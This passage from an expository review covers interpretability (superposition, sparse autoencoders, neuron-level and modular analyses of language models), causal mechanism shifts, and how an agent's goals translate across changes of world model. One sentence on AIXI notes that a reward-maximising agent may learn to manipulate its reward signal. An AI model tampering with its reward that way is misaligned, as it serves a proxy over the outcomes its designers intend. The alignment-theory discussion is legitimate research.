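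Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The network's state is the sum of the vectors for the active features. To read a feature, the network multiplies the state by that feature's vector entry by entry, adds the products, and treats a negative total as zero.

| Active features | State | Totals for A, B, C | Final readings |
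|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature active alone is read at full strength, two active together are each read at half strength, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active together. It also makes removal tests harder to interpret. Deleting A's direction sets the first coordinate to zero, which lowers the reading for B from 1 to 0.75 when only B is active. This drop occurs even if the network never uses the two features together.

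If the two coordinates were neurons, the first would respond to all three features. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. Anthropic (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, and used sparse autoencoders instead.

In this example, a sparse autoencoder would turn the two coordinates into three non-negative numbers and rebuild the state as a sum of three learned vectors, weighted by those numbers. Training typically penalises both the rebuilding error and the total of the numbers. If the vectors are A, B and C, the numbers total 1 for each single-feature state. Four vectors pointing left, right, up and down could also rebuild every state, but the numbers for B and C would each total 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. The penalty is therefore lower when the learned vectors match the true features.

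The same penalty can also hide factors. Suppose "red" and "ball" have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Rebuilding a red ball from separate entries takes activations that sum to 2, but a single "red ball" entry takes an activation of only 1.41, the length of the combined vector. If red balls are common and the dictionary has room, training may produce a "red ball" entry even though the model stores colour and shape separately. Many combined entries in an autoencoder are therefore weak evidence that the model stores the factors jointly.

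Early dictionaries also missed much of what models use. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a language model's predictions worsen when a leading autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the residual stream at one layer. The predictions usually fell to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Later versions of the method include crosscoders, which share one dictionary between several models.

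### Features that need several dimensions

In the example, each feature has one direction, but some features need more than one. According to Sheppard and colleagues, language models represent the days of the week in a smooth, regular arrangement. The simplest such arrangement is a circle, with the seven days about 51 degrees apart.

When the days of the week lie on a circle, no fixed vector can represent "one day later". Adding it seven times would have to lead from Monday back to Monday, which is possible only if the vector is zero. A rotation by 51 degrees can represent it. Probes and steering also become less precise. The directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so a probe for Monday also responds to Tuesday. Pushing the activations in a straight line from Monday to Thursday takes them close to the centre of the circle, where no day stands out. A sparse autoencoder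 may also split the circle into seven entries, making one factor look like seven features.

The circle is still compatible with a factored representation, as long as its subspace stays separate from the others. In a July 2024 update, Anthropic's interpretability team similarly considered it much more important that features behave linearly than that each has one dimension. They expected most of their methods to work on multidimensional features with little change.

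### Neurons with one main job

In late 2026, several studies revived the argument for analysing single neurons. These neurons are the hidden units of a transformer's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream.

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activations, called its *poles*, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

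Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated responses come from neurons that branch out as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Image models provide further evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. After architectural changes that didn't alter the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were.

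Cammarata presents the 90% figure as a rough guide because it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, responds weakly to MAGA hats. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reports two critics' objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

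In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more systematically. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. For the strong activations, the researchers traced which earlier neurons caused each one and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one overwhelmingly dominant mode, though some were polysemantic. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier than telling apart passages on similar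 topics.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, extended the removal test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This helps explain how Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, since a model can have a clear label for every neuron and still use too many of them at once for anyone to follow.

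In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions how much of the apparent specialisation comes from routing. The router chooses which tokens an expert's neurons receive, and a neuron that receives only tokens about cooking will look like a cooking neuron whatever it computes. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The reply does not include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, or a test of the 90% estimate.

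In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer John, so its inputs seem unrelated but its contribution is the same. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the 1% rate applies to single occasions, while the audits judged a neuron's activity across many texts.

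Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. The lens averages Jacobians, which measure how small changes in activations affect later results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text contribute very noisy values that corrupt this average, so the 1% estimate depends on an imperfect tool.

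A representation can be joint even if each neuron responds to only one kind of thing. The toy network could have one neuron for each of its sixty kinds of object, including one for small red balls. Each neuron would be easy to describe, but the representation would be fully joint. A factored code with one neuron for each of the five shapes, four colours and three sizes would need only 12. In Cammarata's image models, a small network has one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has neurons for many specific kinds of car. Those neurons could correspond to separate properties or to particular combinations of them, and counting the neurons that respond to one kind of thing doesn't distinguish the two.

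Even when individual neurons are clean, the residual stream can still hold features in superposition. Each MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, but the stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors that the neurons add to it cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

Groups of neurons may be a better place to look for factors. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. However, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that selected neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

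### Separate routes for meaning and spelling

Some of the clearest evidence of separate computation in language models comes from attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified two groups of heads that copy earlier text, *token heads*, which copy it one token at a time, and *concept heads*, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

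To find concept heads, the researchers used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They recorded each head's output just before the word's second appearance. They inserted this output into a run whose earlier text did not contain the word, and measured whether "ax" became more likely after "w". A head that raises the probability of "ax" must carry information about more than the next token. A similar test with random tokens identified the token heads, and few heads ranked highly on both tests.

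The researchers then disabled each group by replacing its activations with their averages. In Llama-2-7B, disabling concept heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms but not verbatim copying. Disabling token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but did not hurt tasks that depend on meaning. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it would normally have copied exactly. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear when the token heads were disabled.

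Copying ordinary English words still worked after either intervention, because either route can do it. A researcher who tested only the concept heads on this task would wrongly conclude that they play no part in it.

The two groups of heads also helped to separate meaning from spelling. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, summed the matrices that 80 concept heads use to read from and write to the residual stream. They applied the result to the activations for single words and tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed activations. The corresponding matrix for token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

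With 80 heads, each matrix retains some information from every direction, so the matrices do not strictly isolate two subspaces. But accuracy held up when the researchers kept only the strongest 256 of 4,096 directions, so most of the useful information occupies a much smaller space. They did not measure the angle between the two spaces, and pluralising nouns worked in both, so the evidence supports separable content but not orthogonality. The method is also unsuited to opposites, for the same reason that no fixed vector can mean "one day later". If one vector turned "possible" into "impossible" and "impossible" back into "possible", adding it twice would change nothing, so the vector would have to be zero.

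### Damage within and across functions

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether abilities broader than processing meaning and spelling also use separate components. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each problem had a near-identical partner with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate each MLP neuron's effect on a task, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two versions by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. They then selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on each task.

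Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. To test the estimates, the researchers replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the partner problems. This cut accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Language was the most separate domain. Disabling its neurons cut accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on the remaining domains. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed the split between language and the other domains but not the finer divisions among those domains, so the finer structure seems to reflect more than differences in vocabulary between domains.

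These results are good evidence of separable computation, but the method selects neurons that distinguish one answer from another, so it may miss general-purpose components that the domains share. A neuron that behaves identically for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 scores zero, even if every sum depends on it. The selected neurons also overlap by 3.0% between domains, which is at least thirty times what chance would produce, since two random sets of this size would share about 0.1% of their neurons at most.

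Functions within language are harder to separate. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in 11 models for attention heads whose removal makes the output resemble aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Removing one set of heads produced the broken grammar of Broca's aphasia, and removing another produced the fluent but incoherent speech of Wernicke's. For the same model and task, typically 54% of the heads in the smaller set were also in the larger one, about three times as many as expected by chance. Nearly all the removals also impaired answers to new prompts, but only 1 of 184 such answers showed the intended type of aphasia.

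The researchers also steered intact models by adding the average difference between activations for patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts. This worked better on new prompts. At least one of two experts judged 44 of 76 answers steered towards Broca's aphasia to be Broca-like, compared with 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. The two steering directions were still similar, with median cosine similarities between 0.79 and 0.90, but they diverged once the researchers removed what all types of aphasia had in common. The models therefore seem to represent grammar and coherence partly separately, even though the heads the search found do not form separate modules.

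Much of this agrees with Han and colleagues, who also found substantial overlap within language. The studies differ on how far damage spreads, but they also intervened differently. The aphasia search removed whole attention heads, sometimes a hundred at once, to produce a particular kind of output. Han and colleagues mainly swapped the values of a small fraction of neurons, although they got similar results when they set those neurons to zero or to their averages.

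Studies disagree more clearly about whether modules match familiar human categories. Han and colleagues grouped their tasks by shared neurons alone and largely recovered the four domains. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) found groups of components with similar patterns of skills in Llama and Vicuna models, but those groups did not match predefined cognitive functions. The two studies used different models, components and categories, which may explain the disagreement.

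Some divisions may also cut across subjects. Gurnee and colleagues report that language models keep a small set of representations available for report and flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. A concept could belong to either group depending on how the model is using it, so a search for a language module or a physics module would miss this division.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate ablations in the same way as they complicate work on single neurons. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) cautions that damage to an expert may look local partly because the router sends that expert only certain tokens. Repeating the ablation after sending the same tokens through different experts would help show whether the specialisation lies in the experts or in the routing.

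## The view that change affects only a few mechanisms at a time

Research on causation provides the main reason to expect that a network with separate factors won't have to revise most of them when its concepts change. The argument is that most changes in the world alter only one or two of the processes that produce the data, so a network whose parts match those processes should be able to keep most of what it has learned.

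### One change, two descriptions

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the idea with weather stations. A station's altitude affects its temperature, but its temperature does not affect its altitude. The joint distribution of altitude A and temperature T splits into two parts in either order:

P(A, T) = P(A) · P(T | A) = P(T) · P(A | T)

The split into P(A) and P(T | A) follows the causal direction. P(A) describes a country's terrain, and P(T | A) describes the physics that makes high places cold. Austria and Switzerland differ in terrain but share the same physics, so P(A) changes between them while P(T | A) stays roughly the same. The table uses invented numbers for stations that are each high or low and cold or mild.

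| Split | Probability that | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | a station is high | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Causal | a high station is cold | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Causal | a low station is cold | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reverse | a station is cold | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Reverse | a cold station is high | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Reverse | a mild station is high | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The change alters one number in the causal split but all three in the reverse split. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, prove a general version of this result for two variables. If one variable causes the other, a change in either part of the causal split changes both parts of the reverse split, unless effects happen to cancel exactly.

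With more variables, the *causal factorisation* has one term for each variable, which gives its probability in light of its direct causes:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

Each term is a *mechanism*. According to the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The principle applies to mechanisms, not variables, so altitude and temperature can be strongly correlated even though terrain and physics are independent. Schölkopf and colleagues draw from it the *sparse mechanism shift hypothesis* that small changes in a distribution usually alter only a few of its mechanisms.

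The hypothesis describes a tendency, and its formal version is weak. Perry and colleagues require only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not. They also point out that two environments may differ in a single mechanism, yet nearly every mechanism may vary across many environments. Likewise, a model could end up far from where it started after many sparse updates.

A sparse change can also have wide effects. The physics is the same in both countries, but the share of cold stations rises from 50% to 68%, which would affect anything that depends on temperature, such as heating costs.

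### Nine parameters or ninety-nine

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, based an argument about how fast models learn on this asymmetry. Suppose A causes B and each has ten possible values. A model in the causal direction needs 9 free parameters for P(A), because the ten probabilities sum to one, and 90 for P(B | A), which has ten rows of nine. The reverse model also has 99 parameters, and with enough data from a single distribution, both fit equally well. But if P(A) changes, the causal model has to relearn only 9 parameters, and the reverse model all 99.

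If a part of the model is already correct and its mechanism has not changed, its expected gradient is zero, so ordinary gradient descent changes it only through random noise. The proof assumes that each part has its own parameters and the right causes as inputs.

To test the argument, the researchers trained both models on 100 distributions and changed P(A) in 100 ways for each, for a total of 10,000 runs. The causal model adapted faster. The gap between the models was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually closed as both learned the new distribution.

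Speed of adaptation can therefore help reveal the right factorisation. The researchers had the learner assign a probability to A causing B, starting at 50%. In each episode the distribution changed, both models trained on a few examples, and the probability shifted towards the model that had predicted them better. It settled on the correct direction within 500 episodes. In another test, the learner saw A and B only after a rotation had mixed them, as in the earlier example of lightness and size. By favouring fast adaptation, it also learned an angle that undid the mixing.

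The parameter count makes the argument look stronger than it is. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* that the number of examples gradient descent needs depends mostly on how far the parameters have to move, and usually not on how many of them have to change. When the cause changes, the causal model still adapts faster, because for variables with K values the squared distance the reverse model has to cover is at least K times as large.

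The reverse model can adapt faster than the causal model when the effect changes. Le Priol and colleagues studied changes that cut the effect's link to its cause, so the causal model must relearn P(B | A) for every value of A. In simulations with 20 values, the reverse model adapted faster under one way of generating the distributions, and neither model had a consistent advantage under another. Even under the first, the causal model was faster on average when changes to the cause and changes to the effect were equally common. Fast adaptation is a useful clue to the right factorisation, but it can mislead if most changes affect a particular kind of mechanism.

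These cases also show that a change to a few mechanisms can change many parameters. In the ten-value example, P(B | A) is one of the two mechanisms but has 90 of the 99 parameters.

### Using sparse changes to find the factors

Sparse changes can also supply some of the extra information that identifiability requires. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) give the example of a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball. The learner sees only images and the commands an operator sends to the robot.

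The tree's position depends only on its own past. The robot's position depends on its own past, the tree (which it can bump into) and the command. The ball's position depends on its own past, the robot and the tree. That makes seven dependencies. A model that instead tracks the sum and the difference of the tree's and robot's positions can produce the same images, but each of these two variables depends on the pasts of both variables and on the command, which brings the total to nine. Choosing the model with the fewest dependencies among those that fit the data equally well therefore represents the objects with separate variables.

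Lachapelle and colleagues prove this in general by assuming that the model fits the data exactly, that the dependencies vary enough from one situation to another, and that the pattern of dependencies singles out each factor. An action can affect several factors without violating these assumptions. For example, if three actions each affect a different pair of three factors, each factor is still the only one that two particular actions both affect. In synthetic tests with ten hidden factors, penalising dependencies brought the learned factors closer to the true ones. Without the penalty, the method performed about as well as earlier methods.

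Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2026), in *From Pixels to Factors*, apply the idea to agents that act on what they see. Their method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), compares what happens after an action with what happens when the agent does nothing. Take a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour, both of which occasionally change without anyone touching the switches. Dividing the probability of some next state after pressing the power switch by its probability after doing nothing gives

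[P(power | press) · P(colour | nothing)] / [P(power | nothing) · P(colour | nothing)]

The colour terms cancel, so the ratio depends only on power. The same cancellation works for images of the lamp, because converting states to images contributes the same term to the numerator and denominator. ACF trains classifiers to estimate these ratios. The researchers expect this training to push each controllable factor into its own latent.

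They tested ACF on four simple games in which the true factors are known. The scores below measure how well each latent predicts its matching factor, corrected for natural correlations between factors. A perfect score is 1. The contrastive baseline learns to distinguish real transitions from false ones but does not use the sparsity of actions.

| Game | ACF | Contrastive baseline | Lachapelle and colleagues |
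|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.632 |
| Four rooms | 0.792 | 0.151 | 0.000 |
| Taxi | 0.635 | 0.532 | 0.215 |
| Door and key | 0.494 | 0.402 | 0.220 |

ACF did best in every game, but it recovered the factors almost completely only in the simplest one. In the four-rooms game, the coordinate that changes when the agent moves forward depends on which way it faces, which is a problem for a method that assumes one fixed pattern of dependencies. In the taxi game, a passenger on board moves whenever the taxi does. ACF is not designed to separate factors that no action controls, such as the position of the door in the door-and-key game. In that game, the strongest link between a latent and a wrong factor averaged 0.709, higher than the average for correct matches.

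Despite the partial recovery, planning in the taxi game worked better with ACF's factors than with the other learned representations, though not as well as with factors chosen by an expert. However, the method requires that the agent can choose to do nothing and that actions have immediate, visible effects.

### From the world to the network

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is about the world. A sparse change in the world produces a sparse change in a network only if the network's factors match the world's mechanisms. Suppose lightness z₁ and size z₂ used to stay constant, and lightness now halves at every step. A network that stores them separately has to change one number in its rule, from 1 to 0.5. A network that stores the rotated variables u₁ and u₂ used to leave each of them unchanged, but now needs the rule

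next u₁ = 0.75u₁ + 0.25u₂  next u₂ = 0.25u₁ + 0.75u₂

All four numbers in the rule have changed, but the change is still local in terms of subspaces because it affects the state only along the lightness direction. It would not be local in this sense if the network had mixed the two factors nonlinearly.

One theoretical result gives a reason to expect some match in capable agents. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. The proof recovers such a model from the agent's choices under those changes. It does not show that the agent stores each mechanism separately, which a local update requires.

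Updates can be very local when designers build separate mechanisms into a model. *Variational Causal Dynamics* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2022) tests this on four simulated particles that push and pull on one another. For each latent dimension, its model has a small network and a switch that determines whether the model reuses or relearns that network in a new environment. In the easier version of the task, where the inputs were mixtures of the particles' coordinates instead of images, the researchers restricted one particle's movement, and the model traced the change to a single latent dimension after one trajectory. The baselines, which lacked separate mechanisms, overfitted when they had few trajectories. But training penalised every mechanism that the model relearned, so the experiment shows only that a sparse update can be enough. It doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would find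 one.

Ordinary transformers may lack the structure that such an update needs, because accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network's internal connections match the world's mechanisms. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) compared a standard transformer with one trained under a penalty on connections between objects. Both received each object as a separate input and predicted about equally well in a version of Pong, a physics simulation and real traffic. But the standard transformer's attention patterns matched the true causal links less closely, with an average of 6.4 wrong or missing links in Pong, compared with 1.5 for the penalised one. Attention patterns are an imperfect guide to what a model uses, so the researchers also removed objects that had no influence on the outcome. In the physics simulation, this changed the standard transformer's prediction error by 138% on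 average.

The sparse transformer also adapted better to changed environments when given five recorded trajectories. However, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the standard transformer, whereas for the sparse one they searched for a single vector to describe the change, so some of the advantage may come from the smaller search. They note that a completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, may have no suitable vector, while fine-tuning could learn it with enough data.

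In a smaller experiment, sparse structure stopped errors from spreading between objects but did little to help the model learn how objects move. Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), in *Modeling What Changes*, trained networks to predict how boxes move when a simulated robot pushes them. A dense network that predicted all the positions together moved boxes that should have stayed still. Giving each box a gate that determines whether it moves cut the error on unmoved boxes from 0.211 to 0.001 in scenes with three boxes. For the boxes that did move, the gated model was barely better than a prediction of no movement (an error of 0.426 compared with 0.446 in scenes with five boxes).

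Even separate latents for each object may not stay separate when objects interact. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) trained a model on images of a robot arm, with different latents for each object's position, scale and appearance. The model reconstructed scenes well, including unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour. But across 39 contacts in ten episodes, all three kinds of latent shifted around the moment of contact. An object's position should change when the arm pushes it, but the latents began to shift up to ten frames earlier, when the arm was only nearby.

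Agents that used these latents learned to reach for an object but struggled to grasp and lift it. They did worse than agents using DreamerV3, a world model that does not separate objects. Ferraro and colleagues suspect the shifting latents caused the failure, though they did not test this by correcting the shifts. The shifts occurred while the model was running rather than through further training, so they are not ontology shifts. But they suggest that a local change could spread. If the arm's approach alters the latents for a nearby object, relearning how the arm moves could also disturb predictions about that object.

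SPARTAN handles interactions by letting the links between objects vary from moment to moment. Two billiard balls that are far apart do not affect each other, but just before they collide, each ball's next position depends on the other's. A fixed graph has to include every link that could matter, so it is almost fully connected and few changes look sparse.

All these versions of the argument also take the variables as given. Perry and colleagues assume that every environment has the same variables and causal links, and that only the mechanisms differ. In the toy world, colours that begin to fade fit this assumption. When tiles replace objects, the old and new descriptions have no common list of mechanisms, so the hypothesis doesn't predict how many will change.

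## How values defined in one ontology carry over to another

When an ontology shift replaces the variables themselves, an agent has to translate any goal stated in the old terms before it can pursue it. For example, an agent that wants as many red balls as possible can't rate arrangements of tiles without such a translation.

Precise goals have this problem too. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines a machine with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, defined as carbon atoms each covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. But suppose the programmers treated atoms as basic, and the machine then learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and the original goal doesn't specify which arrangements of them count as carbon.

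An agent could avoid the problem by valuing only its own sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever model it adopts. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the agent. A reward signal is only a proxy for that world, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

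### Two models that simulate each other

De Blanc's alternative is to match the new model's states to the old ones and carry the goal across. A map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The value of a new state s′ is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U_old(s)

where the sum runs over all old states s. If a new state corresponds to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7, and otherwise to a worthless one, it is worth 0.7.

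De Blanc chooses φ to make the two models as interchangeable as possible. This requires a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. An agent can predict an action's effect directly in the new model, or it can translate its current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. If the matrices T₀ and T₁ describe the action's effects in the old and new models, a good pair of maps makes φ⁻¹T₀φ close to T₁, and φT₁φ⁻¹ close to T₀. Matching states should also lead to the same sensor readings. A search program adjusts both maps to minimise the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence. The search does not use the agent's goal, so the same φ can be used for every goal.

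### A corridor with one more cell

De Blanc tried the method on the agent whose four-cell corridor turns out to have five cells. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The table shows how the best map from ten searches translates different goals. Each goal assigns 1 to the old cell or cells it names and 0 to the rest.

| Goal in the old corridor | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
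|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second cell | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second or third cell | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

The goal at the right end carries over unchanged. The agent can see that end in both models, so a map that matched it to any other cell would predict the wrong sensor readings. The second cell has no such marker. In the old corridor, it is one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, the second cell is one step from the left end, but the third is two steps from the right end. The map gives full value to one of these cells and about half to the other. The goal of standing anywhere except at the ends carries over almost perfectly, because it does not depend on telling the middle cells apart.

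The same shift therefore preserves some values and blurs others, even though it affects only position. The blurring may not change behaviour. An agent with the second-cell goal still does best by standing in the second cell. But if it starts in the third cell and the penalty for a step is more than 0.497, it now stays there. If the third cell had kept a value of zero, the agent would have moved at any penalty below 1.

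De Blanc says that translating from one model to the other and back gives a result close to the original. This is true of the two ends, but the new middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276. The simulation is also poor there. If the agent uses the old model to predict a step right from the middle cell, it expects to land on the right end about half the time, but in the new model it always lands one cell short of that end.

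The map can also give a definite answer that is wrong. In the old corridor, the right end was also three steps from the left end. If the designers cared about that distance, the agent should now stand in the fourth cell, which the map values at zero. De Blanc mentions this reading as less plausible but possible. Nobody can tell from the structure of the two models which description the designers had in mind.

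Because its probabilities sum to one, φ also has to match every new state to some mixture of old ones, and cannot mark a state as having no counterpart. Suppose someone's duties all rest on pleasing dead ancestors, and they stop believing that the ancestors survive in any form. They might drop the duties, keep them for other reasons, or reinterpret what it means to please an ancestor. Comparing the old and new beliefs does not settle which they should do. De Blanc suggests studying how people resolve such crises, and calls the mapping method ad hoc. The method covers only models with a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions, and the computation becomes infeasible for large models.

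### Concepts that another model must contain

A designer could instead state goals in terms of concepts that are likely to survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a guarantee of this kind for some concepts. They start from a worry associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures, as when one uses lightness and size and the other uses rotated mixtures of them.

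In practice, people understand one another, and babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell also cite signs that different neural networks learn similar representations. But these networks train on similar human-made data, which might be enough to explain the similarity.

Their theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains these observations with hidden quantities of its own, called latent variables. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

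- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part of the world is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂ in Bob's model. In the exact case, this follows because redundancy lets Alice compute her latent from either X₁ or X₂ alone, with the same result. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are independent too. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Alice's latent has only one possible value once Bob's is known.

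Wentworth and Lorell also show that only natural latents carry this guarantee. Bob might use the raw record of X₁ as his latent, since it trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. By the same argument, X₂ must also determine it, which gives the redundancy condition. But a concept that fails the conditions may still have a translation, because the failure shows only that some possible Bob lacks the concept. Agents that store raw records as their concepts may be rare.

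This makes De Blanc's temperature example look less troubling. Measurements of any sizeable part of a gas at equilibrium give nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, distant parts give almost no further information about each other. Temperature is therefore approximately natural. A quantum model that predicts the same measurements and explains why distant parts of the gas agree must carry information about temperature, whether or not it represents atoms. The goal is safer if its designer states it in terms of temperature rather than the movement of atoms.

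The theorem guarantees that the information in a natural latent carries over, but not that its division into factors does. A gear's temperature and its speed of rotation can both be read from many separate patches of the gear. If the pair is a natural latent, so is the pair made of their sum and difference (in suitable units), because each pair can be calculated from the other. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of the wider research programme, counts temperature and rotational speed as natural concepts but not arbitrary combinations of them. That distinction doesn't follow from the theorem. After an ontology shift, a goal about temperature could still translate exactly, but into a goal that depends on every variable in the new model.

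### Tossing a biased coin

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Alice draws a coin and tosses it ten times, then ten more. The kind of coin mediates exactly between the two sets of tosses, because once she knows it, the first ten give her no further information about the next ten. It is also nearly redundant, because seeing either set leaves her with only 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the kind, on average.

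Bob has never thought about kinds of coin, and predicts the second set of tosses from the number of heads in the first, or perhaps with a large neural network. In the approximate version of the theorem, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Any latent Bob uses that mediates exactly therefore determines the kind of coin to within about 0.005 bits. So if Alice wants to collect coins that favour heads, her goal translates almost exactly into Bob's model.

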